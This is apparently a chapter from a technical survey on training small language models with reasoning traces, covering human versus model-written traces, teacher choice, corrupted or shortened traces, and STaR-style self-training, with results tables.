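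In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues trained a student model to give answers and write explanations as separate tasks. A marker at the start of the prompt determined which it produced, so in use it could answer without writing an explanation. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, a student with 770 million parameters outperformed PaLM, the model that had written its explanations and was about 700 times its size. The student had trained on human answers and PaLM's explanations for 80% of the task's dataset, whereas PaLM worked from a few examples in its prompt.

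### Human and model traces for the same problems

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of writer directly. Their students were small base models from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. One of their sources was MATH, which has 7,500 competition problems with human solutions for training and 500 separate problems for testing. The main teacher was a larger Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. For each training problem, the researchers sampled 64 solutions, sorted them by whether the final answer was right, and randomly picked one right and one wrong solution where both existed.

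This gave them three training sets: human solutions, model traces with right answers, and model traces with wrong answers. For a fourth, they told the teacher to reword the human solutions, keeping them correct and adding no detail. They repeated the main comparison on GSM8K and on MBPP, a collection of short Python programming tasks. The teacher seldom failed on GSM8K, so they used only 594 examples from each set to keep the sizes equal. For MBPP they used 354.

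The table gives the students' accuracy in percent. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Student and test | Human traces | Model traces, right answers | Model traces, wrong answers | Human traces, reworded by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, MATH | 17 | 23 | 19 | 20 |
| Gemma 9B, MATH | 30 | 34 | 32 | 37 |
| Gemma 2B, GSM8K | 29 | 38 | 40 | – |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 39 | 58 | 59 | – |
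| Gemma 2B, MBPP | 22 | 29 | 26 | 28 |
| Llama 8B, MBPP | 40 | 49 | 43 | 45 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MBPP | 28 | 47 | 45 | 46 |

Model-written traces with correct answers beat human traces in every row, by 4 to 19 points. On MATH, the smaller Gemma model seems to have learned almost nothing from the human solutions. It had already scored 17% before training, with four worked examples in its prompt.

More surprisingly, traces with wrong answers also beat human ones in every row. This is partly because a trace can be useful even if its answer is wrong. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer traces and ten right-answer traces from the Gemma teacher. Six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor faults, while four of the right-answer traces were fundamentally flawed. For example, one problem asked how many four-course programs a student could choose from six courses if English and at least one mathematics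 course were compulsory. The answer is nine, because there are three programs with both algebra and geometry, three with only algebra and three with only geometry. The teacher also got nine, but by counting the programs with both courses three times.

Correctness did matter when the same model wrote both the right and wrong solutions and a single mistake could make the answer wrong. In the number game Countdown, the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. Gemma 2B solved 36% of these puzzles after training on right solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones.

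Chandra and colleagues attribute the advantage of model traces mainly to familiarity, meaning that the traces resemble text the student might have written. Before training on MATH, Gemma 2B had a loss of 0.86 per token on the human solutions and 0.57 on the teacher's correct solutions, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 42% and 57%. The reworded solutions support this explanation, because they kept the human content and the students still learned more from them than from the originals. They were the best training set for Gemma 9B.

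But the rewording made the text only slightly more predictable. It lowered the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, from 4.00 to 3.87, which is a small change to account for a gain of seven points. The teacher may also have spelled out steps that the human writers had skipped, despite its instructions. Skipped steps can't fully explain the gain either, because GSM8K's writers had tried to explain everything and their solutions still did much worse.

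The smaller differences in the table need caution, because Chandra and colleagues report each student's highest test accuracy at any point in training, which inflates all the results, and a two-point difference on MATH is only ten problems. The benefit also depends on what a student can already do. Qwen 1.5B solved 53% of MATH and 69% of GSM8K before any fine-tuning, and no set of traces improved it much on either.

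### Whether a stronger teacher is better

If familiarity helps, a very strong teacher could be a poor choice for a weak student. Li and colleagues tested this with ten students from the Qwen and Llama families that had already been through general instruction training, using traces for the MATH training problems. One comparison was between traces from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter one. The other was between two 32-billion-parameter teachers, one that wrote short solutions and one, QwQ-32B-Preview, that wrote long ones in which it checked and revised its own steps. Each student's score is its average accuracy on five math tests. The table shows how many points each student gained or lost when trained on the larger teacher's traces instead of the smaller one's, and on long traces instead of short ones.

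| Student | Long traces instead of short | Large teacher instead of small |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen 3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen 7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen 14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen 32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama 1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama 8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama 70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

Li and colleagues call this the "small model learnability gap" and place it at 3 billion parameters and below. The table supports that limit for long traces, but the penalty for large teachers has already disappeared at 3 billion. Some of the differences rest on very few problems. Qwen 3B did 3.1 points better with short traces than with long ones, and more than 40% of that difference comes from the 2024 AIME, where it solved three problems instead of one.

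Model size may be a proxy for knowledge here. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and extra mathematical training had a much smaller gap than the ordinary model of that size. Li and colleagues also found that mixing long and short traces helped. With one long trace for every four short ones, Qwen 3B averaged 45.9%, compared with 43.4% for short traces alone and 40.3% for long traces alone.

Kajitsuka and colleagues reran these experiments with the published data and code, and added each student's score before it was trained on any traces, which the original comparison lacked. Most students scored higher before this training than after it, so the experiments had mostly compared how much each teacher's traces lowered the students' scores. They leave the cause open. The students may have forgotten things they knew, or the new traces may have been worse than the material from their earlier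 instruction training. Most of the apparent success of one published remedy for the gap also came from training settings that changed the student less.

Another limitation is that Li and colleagues kept only the training problems that both teachers solved. This isolates the effect of how a teacher writes, but it removes the stronger teacher's advantage of providing more examples and harder ones.

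Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked for tasks on which small models had more to learn. They chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning puzzles, on which the teachers outscored the untrained students by more than 30 points on average. Each teacher's training set included every problem that teacher had solved, and all students were smaller than their teachers. They counted a result as a capacity gap if the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher and this advantage shrank or reversed for larger students.

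In the comparison of a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one, the gap appeared in eight of the 11 tasks on which training helped consistently. In the comparison of short and long traces, it appeared in only two of ten. Where the teachers differed a lot in accuracy, as in sorting words and completing bracket sequences, the stronger teacher's students did as well or better, mainly because that teacher supplied more examples. When Kajitsuka and colleagues limited the examples to problems both teachers had covered, most of the advantage disappeared.

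The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kajitsuka and colleagues say the effect does not consistently dominate, but it held on eight of eleven tasks, which is a lot, although most of their results come from single runs on small test sets. The result that did not carry over from mathematics to the puzzles is the weakness of small students with long traces. For a developer, the practical rule is to check first that training helps at all, and then to prefer the stronger teacher if it solves many more of the problems.

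Even for larger students, a teacher's test scores don't reliably predict how well its students will do. The OpenThoughts project (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), which built open reasoning datasets by testing one design choice at a time, trained students with 7 billion parameters on several teachers' answers to the same questions. QwQ-32B produced better students than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 is many times larger and scored higher on some of the project's target tests. One possible reason, suggested by later work that Yu and colleagues describe, is that teachers that reason directly toward a conclusion can be more effective than teachers that explore many branches.

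### Learning from a weaker model

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, tested whether a model can learn from a weaker supervisor. The researchers had in mind a future in which people must supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, which were answers without reasoning, and then trained a much stronger model on the small model's labels for new examples, including its mistakes. The stronger model usually outperformed its supervisor. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 came close to the level of GPT-3.5, but only with an extra term in the loss that favored GPT-4's own confident answers when they disagreed with the labels.

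Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, tried the same thing with reasoning traces. In their main example, the student was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and special mathematical pretraining, which solved 60.2% of the MATH test. The teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and solved 59.0%. It wrote one trace for each of the harder MATH training problems, and the student made five passes over the traces. They compared this with reinforcement learning (RL) on the student itself, and also tried a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters that solved only 32.2%.

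| Training of the 7-billion-parameter student | MATH accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2 |
| All traces from the 1.5B teacher | 71.2 |
| Only its traces with right answers | 79.0 |
| Only its traces with wrong answers | 70.2 |
| All traces from the 0.5B teacher | 52.0 |
| Only its traces with right answers | 69.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2 |

With the better of the two teachers and a filter for right answers, the student came within about a point of RL. It even beat RL on a 40-problem competition test, though only by two problems. Yuan and colleagues summarize such results as the share of the reasoning gap that weak supervision recovers:

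share recovered = (student after weak traces − weak teacher) / (student after RL − weak teacher).

For the filtered traces, this is (79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0), or 94%. Because the formula measures improvement over the teacher's score and ignores the student's score before training, a very weak teacher can make the result look better than it is. The unfiltered traces of the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher recover 41% by this measure, although training on them lowered the student's score by eight points.

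A weak teacher was useful because of how it worked through a problem. The 1.5-billion-parameter teacher had been trained with RL and wrote long, orderly solutions. Its student scored 71.2% on MATH, while the student of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen teacher without that training scored 67.2%. In one example, the small teacher laid out a sound solution but got the numbers wrong, and its student used the same layout and got them right. The student probably knew most of the mathematics already and learned from the traces to write it out at length.

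This makes the result more dependent on better supervision than it sounds. The method didn't need a teacher that could outperform the student, but the teacher's habits came from earlier RL, and the filter that raised accuracy from 71.2% to 79.0% needed the right answers. Training the student took a twenty-fifth of the time that RL did, but it relied on a teacher that other researchers had already trained. The evidence also all comes from one family of models, in which teacher and student share much of their background and may already write similarly.

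### Traces fitted to the student

By 2026, researchers were adapting traces to the particular student instead of looking for the best writer overall. Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MI-Distillation*, blended two teachers into a series of intermediate ones. One teacher, QwQ-32B, writes long exploratory traces, and the other, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, writes short ones. Both descend from the same base model, so their parameters correspond and the researchers could take a weighted average of each pair:

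blended parameter = λ · (short-trace teacher) + (1 − λ) · (long-trace teacher).

As λ rises from 0 to 1, the traces become steadily shorter. Students with 3 billion parameters typically learned most from an intermediate blend. The comparison is relatively clean because the teachers share an origin and so should have similar factual knowledge, but their accuracy still changes along with their style.

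In the full method, five teachers (four blends and the short-trace model itself) answer each question. The method discards wrong answers and picks the trace that best balances being informative with being learnable. It calculates this score from each token's surprisal, which equals the token's contribution to the student's training loss. A trace needs some surprising tokens to teach the student anything, but if every token is surprising, the trace is too unfamiliar to learn from.

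*Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the student's own attempts. Its method, REDIST, is for questions that require combining facts from several supplied documents. The student makes four attempts at each question, and REDIST selects the most promising. If that attempt's answer is right, a second model revises the reasoning, removing unsupported claims and making the links between facts explicit. If the answer is wrong, the second model is also given the correct answer and repairs the reasoning to reach it. A frozen copy of the student then reads each candidate trace along with the question and documents. REDIST keeps the trace that makes this copy most confident of the correct answer, as long as it also produces that answer.

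Li, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on MuSiQue, a set of such questions, and tested it on new MuSiQue questions and on a different set, 2WikiMultiHopQA. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Training on MuSiQue | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| The student's own right attempts, unedited | 42.6 | 52.1 |
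| The student's best attempts as chosen by the frozen copy, unedited | 55.2 | 57.7 |
| Traces written without seeing the student's attempt | 55.4 | 48.3 |
| Full REDIST | 58.4 | 68.6 |

On the familiar questions, training on answers alone did almost as well as the full method. On the unfamiliar questions, answer-only training made the student worse, while REDIST raised its score by 17 points. The largest effect came from letting the second model see the student's draft. When it wrote a new trace from the same documents without the draft, accuracy on the unfamiliar questions fell by 20 points. This is good evidence that an informative and correct trace can still be unsuitable for a particular student. REDIST still needs a lot of supervision, since it uses verified answers and a second model to edit the drafts.

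An editor's usefulness is hard to predict from how often its repairs succeed. Two editing models fixed almost the same share of failed attempts, about 62%, yet their students scored 68.6% and 62.4% on the unfamiliar questions. REDIST also beat answer-only training and training on unedited traces for three other students. But for the smaller Qwen3-4B, a simpler method that only selects among the student's attempts did slightly better than REDIST on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

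Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, took 5,000 examples of coding work by Anthropic's model Fable 5 and replaced only the reasoning, keeping the questions and answers fixed. The new reasoning came from a generator that Wang trained to write in the style of the Qwen family, given a conversation and its answer. With the new traces, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 68.3% instead of 64.6% on one programming test, HumanEval+, and 59.5% instead of 52.4% on another, MBPP+.

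The evidence is thin for Wang's suggestion that the student found its own family's style easier to learn. Each result comes from a single training run, and the student trained on Fable 5's traces dropped from 66% to 34% on HumanEval+ partway through before recovering. A four-point difference means little when scores swing that much. Another of Wang's results counts against style as the main factor. When Qwen's strongest model supplied both the reasoning and the answers, all in the family style, the student scored only 47% and 25%.

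Most experiments that change the writer of a trace also change several other properties of it. A model's traces differ from a person's in wording, length, level of detail and rate of error. Yu and colleagues make a similar point about long traces, which also have a different structure, provide more tokens to train on, and often come with harder problems and a different teacher. Rewording a human solution or replacing the reasoning before a fixed answer removes some of these differences, but the new writer may still add a missing step or drop a bad one. A developer can use such comparisons to choose a source of traces for a given student. To find out which property of a trace helps the student learn, researchers have to take traces by a single writer and change one property at a time.

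## Experiments that damage, shorten or remove parts of the trace

Researchers have tested what students learn from in a trace by damaging good traces in one particular way and training on the result. The answer affects how capable the author of the traces must be. For example, if students learn just as well from traces full of wrong numbers, an author who often miscalculates may be good enough. In these experiments, students learned well from traces with scattered mistakes but poorly from traces that were incoherent or stopped partway through. Training also tended to help most when the student could already solve some of the problems.

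### Style without ability

By 2023, developers had fine-tuned many open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on up to 150 million tokens. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, academic subjects and programming, these models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best fine-tuned model copied ChatGPT's layout of an overview, a list and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong.

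Gudibande and colleagues thought imitation models fell short of ChatGPT because they lacked knowledge. ChatGPT had learned more in pretraining, and a fine-tuning set perhaps a thousand times smaller than a pretraining corpus could not make up the difference. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. But imitation did work when the task was narrow. A student trained on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples of one kind of factual question came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions.

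Later work showed that training on reasoning traces could improve much more than a model's style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The model's score on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME exams rose from 5 correct answers to 17. These exams are graded only on the final number, so a more confident tone could not have raised the score.

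These results are compatible with the earlier warning, since the training covered only two subjects and the student was much stronger than the models of 2023. Updating fewer than 5% of the parameters also worked about as well as updating all of them, which Li, Cao and colleagues take as a sign that the student was learning a way of working more than new knowledge.

Very small students can still pick up the style of long reasoning without getting better at mathematics. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, trained students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on solutions ranging from long and reflective to short. Students trained on the long solutions learned to write "wait" and "recheck" like their teachers, but in 41 of 54 combinations of student and teacher, they scored lower on mathematics than before training. Most students of the short-answer teachers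 also got worse. The researchers then found a part of the parameter changes that the students of the long-solution teachers had in common. Removing it largely eliminated the reflective style but did not raise average accuracy above its level before training.

### Wrong numbers and scrambled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues also made the best-known attempt to separate the effects of a trace's content from those of its structure. They started with 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, made one kind of change at a time and trained a fresh copy of the 32-billion-parameter student on each version. Some changes altered individual steps, for example by replacing digits with random ones. Others shuffled the steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from solutions to other problems, but left each solution's final write-up unchanged.

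The table gives the student's average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 56.7 |
| Intact | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
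| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| 67% of steps replaced | 52.0 |
| All steps replaced | 44.5 |

The smaller differences may be noise. Removing a fifth of the sentences with words like "wait" lowered the average score by four points, removing half lowered it by less than one, and removing all of them lowered it by three. If harmless changes can move the average that much, the three-point drop from training on traces with wrong final answers may not reflect a real effect. QwQ's failed solutions may also have been mostly sound, like some of the wrong-answer traces that Chandra and colleagues read.

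Random digits probably do so little harm because the right digit is still the most common one. When the researchers redraw 70% of the digits from 0 to 9, the right digit appears 37% of the time (30% from digits left alone and 7% by chance), compared with 7% for each wrong digit. A student that learns these proportions and writes the most probable digit will usually be right. When all the digits are random, each has a probability of 10% and the student cannot learn which is right, which would explain the sudden collapse to 2.7%. Choosing the most common digit, like the majority vote in Zhang and colleagues' chess models, does not correct a mistake that the trace's author makes every time.

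Damage to the order and completeness of the steps was much more harmful. Students trained on fully shuffled traces wrote long answers with many reflective phrases, and over 92% of those answers opened with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Students trained on replaced steps sometimes announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". Solutions with every exploratory step deleted were still correct and fully explained, but training on them made the student worse than no training at all. The dead ends and the recovery from them seem to be part of what makes a trace useful. Yu and colleagues' survey describes a similar 2026 result, in which models trained only on perfect shortest paths did not learn to backtrack.

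The experiment compares small local errors with a loss of coherence across the whole solution. The paper's subtitle summarizes the result as "Structure, not content, is what matters!", but the experiment does not cleanly separate the two, because a combinatorics step in the middle of a geometry solution is wrong content as well as bad structure. An author has to understand the problem fairly well to write a coherent solution, even if the arithmetic is poor.

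### Traces that belong to another problem

A more drastic test gives the student a valid trace for a different problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained half-billion-parameter models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces were logs of the steps taken by A\*, a standard search algorithm. Models trained on correct logs found paths much more reliably than models trained on the paths alone. But models trained on logs from unrelated mazes did about as well as those trained on correct logs, and better on types of maze that were not in the training set.

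In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found that a trace's meaning matters for arithmetic, and that the extra tokens do more than give the model room to compute. The group includes two of the maze researchers. They used iGSM, which generates school word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step, and trained models with 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations. In some training sets, they scrambled all the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace and left the rest intact.

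| Training traces | Up to 15 operations (%) | Exactly 15 (%) | 20 (%) | 23 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Models with irrelevant traces reached 82% accuracy, but models without any trace reached 88%. Many of the problems are short enough to solve without intermediate steps. On those with 15 or more operations, models with irrelevant traces scored close to the 15% they would get by always answering zero. The mazes may be different because the answer is a list of moves, which a model can work out step by step as it writes, whereas the answer to a word problem is a single number.

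Light scrambling, by contrast, did no harm, although the model learned to write scrambled traces itself and none of them passed the checker. The scrambled part still contained the right names and values, and the sentences after it were intact. A trace can therefore help a model without being a valid argument. Even for the model trained only on correct traces, 31.6% of right answers on problems with 23 operations came with an invalid trace.

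*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) gives further evidence that the values in a trace matter more than the wording. It reports experiments on long multiplication and on dynamic programming, which builds an answer from the solutions to smaller problems. Removing everything except numbers and symbols from the traces made little difference. For such tasks, then, a trace has to contain intermediate results that belong to the problem, but it does not have to be well written.

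### A thousand examples or fewer

A model trained from scratch has to learn everything from its traces, while a pretrained one may need very few. The best-known evidence comes from two 2025 datasets, s1K and LIMO. Muennighoff and colleagues chose the 1,000 questions in s1K for difficulty, variety and quality, and LIMO, by Ye and colleagues, has fewer than 1,000. Both groups trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same model trained in the digit and shuffling experiments. Li, Cao and colleagues found that it solved 17% of the 2024 AIME before any training on traces. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained it on an updated version of s1K, and it solved 64%. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning.

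A thousand solutions can't teach much mathematics, so many researchers infer that the ability was already in the base model and the traces brought it out. Li, Cao and colleagues tested something close to this on a set of olympiad problems. One attempt by a trained student succeeded about as often as the best of 2 to 16 attempts by the same student before training, so training had mostly made occasional successes reliable. It also made answers longer. On AIME questions they grew from about 800 tokens to almost 16,000, roughly the combined length of 19 attempts before training. However, a user who generated 19 short attempts instead would still have to find the right one.

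If the inference is right, training should also fail when the base model has little ability to bring out. This is roughly what happened with Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10% of the olympiad problems even with eight attempts and gained only slightly from the traces. The seven other students in that comparison, mostly from the Qwen family, improved noticeably. Kim and colleagues' tiny students also fit the pattern, although they came from three families and had trained on fewer than 2,300 examples each.

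Small datasets also work less well outside mathematics. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to carry out tasks on websites, using recordings of Google's Gemini 3 Pro doing similar tasks. With 285 recordings, the model's success rate rose only from 31.0% to 32.0%, a gain of four tasks out of 381. With 2,322 recordings, it reached 41.5%. The model may have needed more examples because it saw far less web navigation than mathematics in pretraining, but the experiment does not test this.

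Fine-tuning on traces may also do more than bring out existing ability. Yu and colleagues describe several studies in which it increased pass@k, which suggests that the students could solve problems they couldn't solve before. Where fine-tuning does bring out existing ability, whoever writes the traces has less to teach, because the model learned most of the mathematics in pretraining. A developer without a strong base model can't rely on this.

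### Cutting traces short

Lù and Reddy also tested how much reasoning their web agent needed. Gemini had written about 1,000 characters of reasoning in each block, and the researchers either cut every block to a fixed length or removed the reasoning and kept only the actions.

| Training data for the 9-billion-parameter student | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0 |
| Full reasoning | 41.5 |
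| No reasoning, actions only | 33.6 |
| Reasoning cut to 500 characters | 31.0 |
| Reasoning cut to 250 characters | 26.8 |
| Full reasoning, failed attempts included | 37.0 |

The reasoning accounted for about three quarters of the gain. Training on half of each trace was no better than training on none of it, and training on a quarter left the student worse than before. Lù and Reddy attribute this to the student learning to break off mid-thought and act anyway. Including failed attempts also hurt, even though it made the training set larger, whereas wrong answers had little effect in the mathematics experiments. A judge model had sorted the attempts, so some of the rejected ones may have been fine.

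A strong teacher can also produce poor traces if it doesn't write out its reasoning. When Gemini had a larger thinking budget, the student trained on its traces completed only 24.4% of the tasks. Lù and Reddy suspect that Gemini then did more of its reasoning internally and put only a summary in the visible text.

Other cuts are harmless. Hwang and colleagues removed about a fifth of the tokens in their training set, all from the middle of the traces, and compared this with keeping only the beginning or only the end. They averaged the results over competition mathematics, easier mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

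| Student | Full trace (%) | Beginning only (%) | End only (%) | Beginning and end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.5 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 60.0 |

Cutting the middle raised the average by one to two points. This gain is too small to show that shorter traces are better, but it does show that the removed part was not essential. The middle of a long trace often contains repeated checks and abandoned attempts, and the models attended little to it when they wrote their answers. The web agent's traces were already much shorter, and they lost their endings, where the reasoning leads to an action. Which part is removed therefore seems to matter more than how much. Deleting steps throughout the trace, as Li, Cao and colleagues did, is riskier because later steps may refer to the deleted ones.

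Traces may also have a best length. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rose with trace length and then fell, though they also report a common view that longer traces are better. The best length was greater for harder tasks and smaller for more capable models. One possible reason is that splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but adds chances to go wrong. Suppose a model can solve a problem in 2 steps with 70% accuracy each, in 8 steps with 97% each, or in 40 steps with 99% each. Its chances of getting every step right are 49%, 78% and 67%. A more capable model can take larger steps reliably, so its best trace is shorter.

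When Li, Cao and colleagues trained their student on short solutions instead of QwQ's long ones, its average accuracy fell from 56.7% before training to about 44%. But the short solutions came from a different dataset, so they also differed from QwQ's in authorship and quality.

### When new training data have no traces

Companies often adapt a reasoning model to their own field by fine-tuning it on ordinary questions and answers. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, studied what this does to four open reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate reasoning trace, and tested them regularly on chemistry, school mathematics and programming.

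The models quickly began to skip their reasoning or leave it empty, a failure that Twist and colleagues call reasoning-trace collapse. Measuring only accuracy could miss this change, because the models still gave plausible and often correct answers. In several cases, the share of responses with a complete trace fell sharply, but accuracy on those responses remained high. These models had apparently lost the tendency to write out their reasoning more than the ability to do so.

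This happens because, when the trace in the example response is empty, the model minimizes the loss by leaving its own trace empty too. The researchers excluded the trace from the loss so that training neither rewarded nor punished leaving it empty. This preserved much of the reasoning without requiring traces from a teacher. A developer may therefore need traces from a capable author to teach a model to reason, but not to maintain the habit.

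### How good the author has to be

A person or model can write useful training traces even when many of the final answers and individual numbers are wrong, as long as the errors are scattered. The harder requirement is to find a workable approach, keep track of what each step depends on and carry the reasoning through to the end. A model that can do all this for a problem is often close to solving it.

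The main weakness of the evidence is that nearly all the damaged traces were first produced by a capable model or an exact algorithm. Putting random digits into QwQ's traces leaves its choice of method and its checking in the text. A weak author is more likely to choose the wrong method or repeat the same misconception, and those errors do not cancel out. Yuan and colleagues' experiments with two small teachers come closer to testing traces from a weak author, and only the better teacher helped without a filter for right answers.

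The experiments also don't separate several possible causes. Deleting steps shortens the trace, and replacing them changes its subject. Most of the large students were Qwen models that had already been instruction-tuned, which also complicated the work of Kajitsuka and colleagues.

If traces mainly bring out abilities the student model already has, training it on its own best attempts might work almost as well as training it on a teacher's traces. The developer would then need a way to recognize the good attempts.

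## Training on the model's own attempts, checked against known answers

When a problem has a known answer, a developer can pick out a model's promising attempts by comparing their final answers with the known one. Several training methods use this comparison, so they don't need people or stronger models to write most of the reasoning traces in the training set. Someone still has to supply the problems and answers, and developers have often used people or stronger models to get the training started.

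### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started from a common situation, in which a developer has plenty of questions with answers but almost no explanations. Their method, whose name is short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", turns a handful of written explanations, or rationales, into thousands. They used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. For CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, the procedure was as follows:

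1. Put ten questions with written rationales in the prompt, add one of the 9,741 training questions, and have the model write a rationale and an answer. Do this for every training question.
2. Keep the rationales that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, mark the correct option in the prompt and ask for a rationale again. Keep the rationale if it reaches that option, and delete the hint from the stored example.
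4. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything kept so far in this round.
5. Repeat from step 1 with the fine-tuned model until accuracy stops rising.

Zelikman and colleagues call step 3 rationalization. One of their prompts includes the question of where you put your grapes just before checking out, the answer "grocery cart" marked as correct, and an explanation that the answer should be a place where groceries go before checkout. Without this step, the model gets no training signal from the questions it fails, so it stops improving once it stops solving new ones. Step 4 always returns to the original model because further training the same copy would risk overfitting, where the model fits its training examples at the expense of new questions.

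The procedure looks like repeated SFT, but it is also an approximate form of reinforcement learning. Let J be the number of training questions that the model can expect to answer correctly. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest:

∇J = Σ E[ 1(answer is right) · ∇ log P(rationale, answer | question) ], summed over the questions

Here E is the average over the model's own attempts, and 1(answer is right) equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last factor is the change SFT would make to raise the probability of that attempt. If three of the model's ten attempts at a question are right, the estimated gradient is the sum of three SFT updates divided by ten. Discarding the wrong attempts has the same effect as multiplying their updates by zero.

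STaR departs from the exact gradient in two ways. It uses one attempt per question, choosing the most probable token at each step, which reduces random variation but explores fewer solutions. It also updates the model many times on one batch of rationales before the model generates new ones.

On CommonsenseQA, Zelikman and colleagues nearly matched a much larger model that had trained on answers alone.

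| Model and training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, example rationales in the prompt, no training | 36.6 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0 |
| GPT-J, STaR without rationalization | 68.8 |
| GPT-J, STaR | 72.5 |
| GPT-3 (30 times larger), fine-tuned on answers only | 73.0 |

They also taught GPT-J to add numbers of up to five digits, with rationales that work through the digits from right to left. Before training, it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with examples in the prompt. After one round with rationalization it got 32% right, and after 16 rounds it averaged 89.5% over all lengths. GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without rationales reached 76.3%. Without rationalization, the model learned more slowly and generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next.

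School mathematics was much harder. On GSM8K, GPT-J scored 10.7% with STaR and 5.8% when fine-tuned on answers alone. Cobbe and colleagues' model of the same size, trained on human solutions, had scored about twice as high as STaR. The two models were pretrained differently, but the comparison suggests that human traces still helped considerably in 2022. The human solutions covered all the training problems, while GPT-J solved so few that its final training set covered only 29% of them.

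### Where lucky guesses get through

The filter in step 2 checks only the answer, so a rationale can pass by luck. Suppose a model reasons its way to the right answer on 40% of questions and guesses on the rest. With five options, lucky guesses make up 12% of all attempts and 23% of those that pass. With two options, they make up 43% of those that pass. Zelikman and colleagues say that yes-or-no questions confound the method, and they had no way to filter out the bad reasoning.

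Zelikman and colleagues found many poor rationales among the correct CommonsenseQA answers. Some merely repeated the question as an argument, stating that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option has it. But when 20 crowd workers ranked rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, they tended to prefer the ones from after training. The workers preferred these even more strongly over rationales that people had written for the same dataset. The researchers see this as evidence of how hard it is to get good explanations from crowd workers, not as a sign that the model's explanations are at a human level.

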